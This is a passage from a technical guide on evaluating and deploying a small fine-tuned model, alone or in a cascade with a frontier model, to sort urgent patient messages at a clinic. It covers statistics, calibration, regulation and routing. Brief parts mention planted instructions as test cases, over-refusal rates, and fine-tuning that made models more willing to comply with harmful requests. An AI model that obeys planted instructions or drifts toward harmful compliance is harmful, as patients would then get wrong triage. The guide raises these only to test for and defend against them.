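n = 0.095 × (2.487 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,469 for each system

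The clinic can manage with fewer if both systems judge the same messages. Score each message +1 if only the small model finds it, −1 if only the frontier system does, and 0 if they agree. If the systems disagree on 6 per cent of urgent messages and neither is better, these scores have an average of zero and a variance of 0.06:

n = 0.06 × (2.487 / 0.02)² ≈ 928

The sample can be smaller because both systems miss some of the same messages. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 9.5 per cent of urgent messages, and the clinic would again need 1,469. The clinic should estimate the rate of disagreement in a small pilot before choosing a sample size.

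Suppose the clinic tests 928 messages and finds 25 that only the small model caught and 31 that only the frontier system caught. The small model is behind by six messages, or 0.65 percentage points. The lower bound is −1.97 points, so the small model passes. If the frontier system alone had caught 32, the bound would have been −2.09 and the small model would have failed.

These numbers are minimums. With 80 per cent power, one in five equally good replacements fails by chance, and raising the power to 90 per cent takes 1,285 messages. A model that really is 1 point worse is still within the margin, but the clinic would need about 3,700 messages for an 80 per cent chance of showing that.

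The clinic gets 200 urgent messages a day, so 928 arrive within five days. It should still spread the test over several weeks, because five weekdays in June would miss weekends and flu season, and count only one message per patient, because repeated messages about the same chest pain are not independent tests. False alarms are much easier to measure. One day's 19,800 non-urgent messages are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent to within about 0.3 percentage points.

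### Unusual messages and other languages

A model can do well on the inbox as a whole and still fail on particular kinds of messages. The clinic should collect or write a separate set of difficult messages, such as a two-word message, a refill request that mentions chest pain in its last line, a mother writing from her own account about her baby, and a message containing a planted instruction. It can also take 100 urgent messages and make one harmless change to each, such as adding a cheerful greeting or changing the patient's sex where that is medically irrelevant. If the model's label for a message changes, the model has made an error that probably wouldn't show up in its average score.

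Results for these messages should stay out of the main score. The messages are deliberately harder than those in the real inbox, so including them would distort the estimate of how many patients the model will miss.

Smaller language groups rarely send enough messages for a full comparison. If 5 per cent of the clinic's patients write in Portuguese, they send about 10 urgent messages a day, and collecting the 928 needed for a full comparison would take three months. After six days the clinic would have 60, and even if the replacement model caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. Translated messages can fill part of the gap if a native speaker checks that they sound like something a patient would write. Until the evidence is good enough, nurses should keep reading every message in that language themselves.

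### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 10 per cent of the messages it gives a 10 per cent chance of being urgent should turn out to be urgent. Calibration matters because the clinic will set its threshold on these probabilities.

Training data can easily upset calibration. Suppose half the training messages were urgent, because the clinic picked old messages to include plenty of emergencies. In the live inbox only 1 per cent are urgent, so the model's probabilities will be far too high. If urgent messages look the same in both places, the clinic can correct the odds, which are the probability of urgent divided by the probability of not urgent:

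corrected odds = model's odds × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.5 / 0.5)

If the model rates a message 90 per cent likely to be urgent, the odds are 9 to 1. The corrected odds are about 0.09 to 1, a probability of 8 per cent. A nurse who took the 90 per cent figure literally would soon stop trusting the model.

The clinic then has to check the result on an ordinary mix of messages, sorted into groups by probability. The group with the lowest probabilities deserves the most attention, because those messages may go unread for hours. If the model gives 10,000 messages a 0.1 per cent chance of being urgent, about 10 should be urgent. If nurses find 40, the model is badly overconfident that these messages can wait.

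### Checking replies and the judges that score them

Tests of a model that drafts replies need to score refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of harmless ones. SafeTune does this with OR-Bench, a public test that contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Refusing a harmful request raises the safety score, while refusing a harmless one counts only towards the over-refusal rate.

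The distinction affects which model the clinic would choose. Nikkumbh and colleagues tried to limit the loss of safety by adding a few dozen of the base model's own refusals to the training data, each copied several times. Using five copies of each reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers more than SafeGrad did, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

An automated judge will probably score most of the replies, and the clinic has to check it in each language. Nikkumbh and colleagues labelled 120 answers, about 30 in each of four languages, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and required 80 per cent agreement. Qwen3Guard passed in English and Chinese, only just passed in Korean with 24 of 30, and failed in Swahili. Three other judges failed in Korean, and one of them agreed with only 11 of the 30 English labels. Thirty answers is a small sample, and a score of 24 is compatible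 with true agreement of about 61 to 92 per cent, so the clinic should label more if it can.

People don't need to read every answer. Two of the Korean readers read the answers to all 53 requests on which the judge's verdict had changed after fine-tuning, plus a sample of 97 of the other 238. To estimate the change across all 291, the clinic would add the change among the 53 to 238/97 times the change in the sample. Reading the answers with changed verdicts is the most productive part. For another reader, who covered 225 of the requests, the number of unsafe answers rose by 17, and the same 53 requests accounted for 16 of that increase. The sample is still necessary because it can reveal harm that the judge missed both before and after fine-tuning.

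Readers should not know which model wrote which reply. They should also mark nonsensical replies separately, because judges often mistake these for harmful ones. The test requests also need checking. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reviewed 100 prompts that GPT-4o had sorted by user intent, they agreed with 78 of its decisions.

The clinic can also check whether its tests work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares this to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice and reads 100 grams for a 100-gram weight. To produce drift of known strength, its researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The harmful advice made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests than correct advice did. The clinic could similarly train a spare copy of its model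 on some bad advice. If its tests can't tell the spare copy from the original, passing them is very weak evidence that the original is safe.

### Silent running and staged release

In a silent run, the small system labels every live message as it arrives, but nobody in the clinic sees its labels. The frontier system labels the same messages, and it can also run silently if the clinic has not yet used it for sorting. The nurses work as usual, and their decisions supply most of the reference labels. A physician then reads the messages on which the systems or the nurse disagreed, without knowing which of them gave which label. This takes little of the physician's time, but it can't find urgent messages that both systems and the nurse missed, so the physician should also read a random sample of the rest.

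Running the system on live messages exposes faults that testing on old ones can't. The system may time out on a busy Monday or drop messages that contain only a photograph. The clinic should therefore count misses from the inbox rather than the model's own log, because the log leaves out messages that never reached the model, and the patients who sent them are still waiting.

A silent run can't show how nurses will behave once they see the labels. They may start skimming anything marked "not urgent". In the first stage of release, the model should do no more than set the order in which nurses read a tenth of the messages, and the nurses should still read every one promptly. That tenth contains about 140 urgent messages a week, and a model that finds 95 per cent of them will miss about seven.

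The clinic also needs a stopping rule before this stage begins. If it stops whenever the model misses 13 or more messages in a week, a model working as expected will trigger the rule in about 2 per cent of weeks, and one whose sensitivity has fallen to 90 per cent in about two weeks out of three. If the model goes a month without triggering the rule, the clinic can extend its use to half the messages and later to all of them, keeping the frontier system ready to take over again.

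After full release, misses become much harder to find. On an ordinary day, a model with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate marks about 18,820 messages "not urgent", and 10 of them are urgent. A nurse who reread 500 of these at random each day would find a missed emergency only about once every four days. Rereading messages that fell just below the threshold is more productive, as is tracing back the messages of patients who phoned again or went to an emergency department. The clinic should also watch the number of messages marked urgent, which should stay near 1,180 a day. A sudden fall to 900 is a good reason to investigate, and the clinic can detect it without labelling any messages.

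### Who is responsible for a modified model

European law treats a general-purpose model separately from the system built around it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that modifies a model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the organisation can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk.

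The clinic is nowhere near these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Three passes over 10,000 messages of 900 tokens, with a model of 8 billion parameters, come to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is about 26,000 times below a third of 10²³. By the same estimate, even the 10.9 billion tokens of further pretraining behind the materials-science model fall short by a factor of about 170. An organisation that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ also warns that the guidelines are not legally binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

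Staying under the threshold does not exempt the clinic from duties for the finished system. Under the guidelines, an organisation that builds a model into a system and puts it into service may be the provider of that system. *Article 25*, from the European Commission's copy of the amended law, adds three ways to become the provider of a system made by someone else. An organisation can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. None of these depends on the amount of computation used, so a new prompt that turned a general chatbot into an emergency triage tool could be enough.

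When responsibility passes to a new provider in this way, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its suppliers about information and access. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A clinic that has only downloaded weights under a standard licence may struggle to get such an agreement, so it should check whether it can get one before choosing a base model.

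Whether these duties apply depends on the use. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a tool like Seth and colleagues' credit model could well be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives an example closer to the clinic's case, a chatbot that judges the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services. That example covers only systems that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, so it doesn't settle whether the clinic's system is high-risk, and the clinic needs legal advice.

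Duties for the uses in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules in Article 25 start on the same dates.

Medical-device law may also apply if the sorter's purpose makes it a device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version of the guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how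 the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Retraining every quarter on new messages might fit such a plan. Using the sorter to draft medical advice would be a new purpose, which the plan might not cover.

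The EU's AI Act similarly excludes changes that the provider planned in its original assessment from its definition of a substantial modification. How this will work in practice is less clear. The Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. A clinic that keeps its signed limits, frozen versions and test results can at least show what it changed and why.

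### Events that require a new test

Approval applies only to the system the clinic tested and the messages used in the tests. The table lists changes to either and what the clinic should repeat after each one.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training data, a new base model or a safety repair | Everything, including the silent run |
| New compression, hardware or serving software | The full comparison on stored messages, then a short silent run |
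| A new prompt, threshold, label or guard model | Every test that the change could affect, including false alarms and over-refusal |
| A new frontier model, or a change in the old one's answers | The comparison with the frontier system |
| A new language, patient group or contact form | Tests on messages from that source |
| New medical guidance on what is urgent | A review of the labels, then everything |
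| A serious miss, a leak or a new kind of manipulation | Tests of that failure, with new examples |
| An unexplained change in the number of messages marked urgent | A fresh sample read by nurses |
| A new task, such as drafting replies | The list of harms, every later step and the legal questions |

A safety repair needs a full test because it may not last. Seth and colleagues leave open whether their repairs survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning. The clinic should also repeat the main comparison on a fixed date each year, because the messages in its inbox can change too slowly for anyone to notice.

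Each new test needs some messages that the clinic has never used. If staff adjust the model after every failure on the same 928 messages, it will eventually pass because they have fitted it to those messages. The old set is still worth keeping because it shows whether a new version misses emergencies that the previous one caught.

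## Dividing the work between a small and a frontier model

The clinic doesn't have to give every message to the same model. In a cascade, the small model reads everything, answers the clear cases and escalates the rest, meaning that it passes them to a frontier model or a person. If e is the share it escalates to the frontier model, the average cost per message is

c = c_small + e × c_frontier

The clinic pays for the small model on every message, at 0.37 cents on its rented card, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs 1.04 cents per message. The cascade therefore costs less than Astra alone as long as e, the share of messages passed on to Astra, stays below 64 per cent.

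### What the clinic gains

Suppose the small model alone would miss 16 of the day's 200 urgent messages (the figures are again illustrative). It escalates 12 of those 16, along with 30 urgent messages that it had right. The frontier model catches 95 per cent of the urgent messages it sees, so it misses about 2 of these 42. The other 4 that the small model missed are never escalated, so the clinic misses about 6 in all and catches 97 per cent, more than either model would catch alone.

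If the small model escalates only 4 of its 16 misses, the clinic misses about 14 urgent messages in total and catches 93 per cent, compared with 92 per cent without any escalation. The bill is the same in both cases. If the small model also escalates 5 per cent of the non-urgent messages, about 1,030 messages a day go to Astra and the clinic pays about $85. The gain depends on whether the small model is unsure when it is wrong, which cannot be inferred from its accuracy or cost.

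More generally, let k be the number of misses the small model escalates, r the number of urgent messages it escalates despite having them right, and f the frontier model's miss rate. The number of misses that escalation prevents is

k(1 − f) − r f

The second term is a loss because the frontier model can overturn a correct label. GPT-5.5 missed 68 per cent of the hazards in the Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues studied. At that rate, escalating the 12 misses and the 30 correct labels would leave the clinic with 33 missed messages instead of 16. The clinic can avoid this by letting the frontier model raise a message's urgency but never lower it, though some false alarms would then remain.

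The 97 and 93 per cent figures assume that the two models err independently, so that the frontier model is as likely to catch an urgent message the small model missed as any other urgent message. This assumption is usually too optimistic.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to escalate any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested this rule on 2,100 decisions about whether school students had shown that they understood a maths problem. Each small model gave an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

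In the table, kappa measures agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, and is 1 when agreement is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Small and large model | AUROC of confidence | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone | Escalated | Cost saved |
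|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% |

The small Gemini model gave only three confidence values, all close to certainty, and no threshold could make it match the large model. GPT-5.4 nano reported low confidence too often, which eliminated much of the saving. The Claude cascade had no statistically detectable loss, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.039, so the cascade would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02.

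The escalated cases were also hard for the large models. Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.819 overall but only 0.471 on the cases that Haiku escalated. The clinic should therefore measure the frontier model's miss rate on escalated messages instead of assuming that its overall miss rate applies. Escalated cases also take longer because both models process them. The Claude cascade had a median response time of 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 for Opus alone, but its slowest 5 per cent of answers took more than 8 seconds.

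In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard also derives how much a confidence score gains over escalating the same share of cases at random. For two models, averaged over all possible shares, the gain in accuracy is

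p_s(1 − p_s)(A_s − ½) − p_f(1 − p_f)(A_f − ½)

Here p_s and p_f are the accuracies of the small and frontier models. A_s is the AUROC of the small model's confidence as a predictor of whether its own answers are correct, and A_f is the AUROC of the same confidence as a predictor of whether the frontier model's answers are correct. On the clinic's urgent messages, with accuracies of 92 and 95 per cent and A_s at 0.85, the gain is 2.6 points if A_f is 0.5 and 1.4 points if A_f is 0.75. The small model's confidence is less useful when it mostly reflects how hard a message is for any model.

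Another way to measure confidence is to have the small model answer several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that this method beat random escalation by up to nine points on school maths problems. It also did well on invented arithmetic problems, but counting the digits and operations in each question worked just as well. The clinic should check that its confidence score does better than a crude measure such as message length.

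Repeated answers also cost money. If the small model answers n times and a frontier answer costs γ times as much as one small-model answer, the cascade is cheaper than the frontier model alone only when

γ > n / (1 − e)

If the small model generates ten answers to each message and 10 per cent of messages are escalated, the split saves money only when γ, the ratio of the frontier model's cost per message to that of a single small-model answer, is above 11. Astra costs only 2.8 times as much per message as the clinic's small model. However, the clinic's card is idle for most of the day, so generating the extra answers would take time but not cost more money.

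In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the operator sets an acceptable error rate instead of a threshold. A set of labelled cases then determines which answers the model can rule out. If one answer remains, the system accepts it, and if several remain, it escalates. As with the non-inferiority margin, the clinic would need to set a separate error rate for urgent messages.

### Separate routers

A router chooses a model before either one has answered, so the small model doesn't run on cases sent to the frontier model. But the router has to predict from the message alone which model will fail. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best five differed by an average of 0.22 points, and the best router on each benchmark was 10 to 30 points below a perfect one. Looking up similar past queries worked about as well as any other method. Using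 ten times the training data and larger, fine-tuned encoders raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are good in general rather than which model will fail on a particular query. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

A router can also learn to send nearly everything to one model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79 per cent of the test cases, and the router almost always chose it. The router's choices looked 79 per cent accurate, but the system scored 39 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with about 83 per cent for perfect routing. The clinic's router would face a similar imbalance because few messages need escalation.

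Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need part of an answer to choose between models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system where the small model hands over partway through an answer if it predicts that it will fail. This could suit a model that drafts replies, but a sorter's one-word answer is too short to hand over partway.

### Rules and disagreement

The clinic could also write rules, such as escalating every message that mentions chest pain, an overdose or a newborn. Rules are easy to check and work even when the model is confidently wrong. But patients often describe an emergency without using the expected words. In Basu and colleagues' study, hand-written rules caught only 10 of the 165 hazards, so they are a poor substitute for a confidence threshold. They also raised just 32 false alarms among 1,835 harmless messages, so adding them to a threshold would cause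 few unnecessary escalations.

Rules work better when a task's difficulty depends on its type. In the home-automation test, sending only planning and code-writing to Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded as often as sending it everything.

Another option is to run two models and send the case to a person when they disagree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* tested this with five pairs of models that sorted patient messages into four levels of urgency. The pairs disagreed on 32 to 43 per cent of messages. When they agreed, they were correct only 54 to 60 per cent of the time, and when they agreed that a message needed urgent review by a clinician, they were correct about a quarter of the time.

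Basu and colleagues counted how many of 13 tools flagged each message. A rule that sent a message to a clinician when at least two tools flagged it caught 155 of the 165 hazards, but sent 88 per cent of all messages to clinicians. Of the 244 messages not sent, 4.1 per cent were hazards, compared with 8.2 per cent of all messages. The team's 156 two-stage combinations required both tools to flag a message, so they couldn't catch a hazard that either tool missed.

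### Mistakes that both models make

If two models have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss the same urgent message is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of open models that judge whether statements are true, and reports a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. The clinic's two models have miss rates of 8 and 5 per cent. They would miss the same urgent message less than once a day if their errors were independent, and nearly four times a day at a correlation of 0.25. At that correlation, the cascade that escalates 12 of the 16 misses would miss about 8 messages instead of 6. That is still fewer than either model would miss alone, but triage errors may be more strongly correlated than errors about facts.

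Choosing a frontier model from a different company does little to reduce shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

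Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong agreed 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. The clinic's sorter has only two labels, so two wrong answers always agree, and agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is right.

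The small and frontier models may make the same error even when both are highly confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about both a statement and its opposite, which catches some errors without labels. The clinic could ask both models whether a message is urgent and, in a separate question, whether it can safely wait. If both models answer yes to both questions, they are both wrong on the same question. The check misses the more dangerous error, in which both models consistently say that an urgent message can wait.

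### Confidence after fine-tuning

Most of these tests used general models, and fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less informative. Training raises the probability of the recorded label, so after several passes through the data a model may be nearly certain of all its answers, including the wrong ones. The medical model in the jargon study, for example, was overconfident.

A sorter trained to write one label may also lose the ability to state its confidence in words, so the clinic should use the probability the model gives to the label. Rescaling the probabilities can make them match the real error rates. A common method divides the log-odds by a constant, but with two labels this leaves the messages in the same order of confidence, so it won't fix a model that is more confident in its misses than in its correct answers.

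After fine-tuning and compressing the model, the clinic has to measure what share of the model's misses fall below the threshold. At 16 misses a day, a week of fully labelled messages provides about 112 misses, enough to tell a model that escalates three-quarters of its misses from one that escalates a quarter. If the share is too low, the clinic could train two or three LoRA versions from different random seeds and escalate the messages on which they disagree, although versions trained on the same labels will share many errors. The clinic also needs a defence against planted instructions, which can make a model give wrong answers with high confidence.

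### Privacy of the escalated messages

Escalating 5 per cent of messages exposes data from far more than 5 per cent of patients. If a patient sends 20 messages a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of escalation, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes to the host. The clinic therefore needs the same contract with the host as it would if it sent every message. The unclear messages it sends may also be more sensitive than the refill requests it keeps.

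The clinic may not control what data leaves the phone. According to Mitchell, Apple's system determines where a task is processed and can send complex tasks to Apple's cloud. If users are promised that their messages will stay on the device, the app has to turn off any such transfer.

The clinic can remove identifiers before it escalates a message. Software on the clinic's server replaces each name or number with a placeholder, keeps a list of the replacements, and puts the details back into any draft reply. As with training data, the software should keep medically relevant details such as age and pregnancy, and some patients will still be identifiable.

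The clinic should also test the frontier model on messages with the identifiers removed. Basu and colleagues removed identifiers before their analysis but did not compare the results with those from the original messages, so their study didn't measure how much this reduces accuracy. Having the small model send a short summary instead would reveal less, but a model that missed a patient's mention of a heavy arm would probably leave it out of the summary too.

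### When the connection fails

If the frontier model does not answer within a fixed wait, perhaps one minute, it is safer to send the message to the top of the nurses' queue than to keep the small model's label, which is least reliable on escalated messages. If messages arrive evenly, a two-hour outage would add about 86 messages to the queue, or less than an hour and a half of reading. The clinic should disconnect the system during testing to check that no message gets stuck waiting for a reply.

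An ambulance crew or a ship's medic may have nobody to escalate to. The small model then has to flag its uncertainty and recommend the more cautious action, such as treating the patient as urgent. It also has to meet the clinic's limits on its own, because a good result for the cascade is weak evidence of how well the small model works alone.

### People as the last step

Nurses could read every escalated message themselves. At one minute per message and $60 an hour, reading 1,030 messages a day would take 17 hours and cost about $1,030, compared with $11 for Astra. Placing a frontier model between the small model and the nurses makes sense if it can settle most of these messages safely. If it forwarded only the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence, the nurses would have about 200 messages to read.

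People find many of these cases hard too. In Burleigh's study, three experts disagreed on 10 per cent of the decisions, and the small models were less confident on those. The patient-triage paper's best results for disagreement assume that people label every escalated message correctly, but nurses will make mistakes. The clinic should have a second nurse or a physician read the most doubtful messages, and should hide the models' labels until the nurse has decided. It also needs enough staff for events like a flu outbreak, which could raise both the number of messages and the share escalated.

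### Full replacement or labelling only

The clinic could also replace the frontier model completely, or use it only to label old messages for training. The table compares these options, again using illustrative figures. The range for the better cascade allows for correlated errors.

| Arrangement | Urgent messages missed a day | Messages sent to the host a day | Model cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
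| Frontier model alone | 10 | 20,000 | $208 |
| Small model alone | 16 | None | $74 |
| Cascade that escalates 12 of 16 misses | 6 to 8 | About 1,030 | $85 |
| Cascade that escalates 4 of 16 misses | 14 | About 1,020 | $85 |
| Small model trained on frontier labels | Depends on the labels | None after training | $74 |

A cascade misses the fewest urgent messages if the small model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but the clinic has to maintain two models and retest the combination whenever either changes. Replacing the frontier model entirely is simpler and keeps live messages in the building. This makes more sense if the small model meets the clinic's limits on its own, or if its confidence is too unreliable for escalation to help.

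Labelling 10,000 old messages with Astra would cost about $104, compared with $20,000 for the nurses. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* cites the usual cost and privacy advantages of local classifiers in radiology, although the hosted GPT-5.3 Chat performed strongly.

The risk is that the frontier model mislabels the small model's training data. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, two researchers reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels for 300 patient messages and changed 38 per cent of them. A classifier trained on 700 unreviewed labels from the same model found 27 per cent of the emergencies, compared with 65 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 examples in its prompt. The test had only 26 emergencies, but the gap is a good reason to have nurses check the labels.

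A general model can also direct the small ones. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for electricity networks in which a general model splits an operator's request into subtasks. It passes these to simulation and optimisation programs, and to small fine-tuned models for jobs such as answering questions about grid rules. This resembles Belcak's advice to keep a strong model for planning. This arrangement suits complicated requests better than a clinic's inbox, because the general model receives every request, which removes the privacy benefit if that model is hosted.

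A cascade can escalate fewer messages over time if the clinic trains the next version of the small model on the nurses' decisions about escalated messages. These are mostly the messages the small model was least confident about, so the training set leaves out its confident mistakes. To catch those, the clinic should also have nurses label a random sample of the messages that the small model did not escalate.
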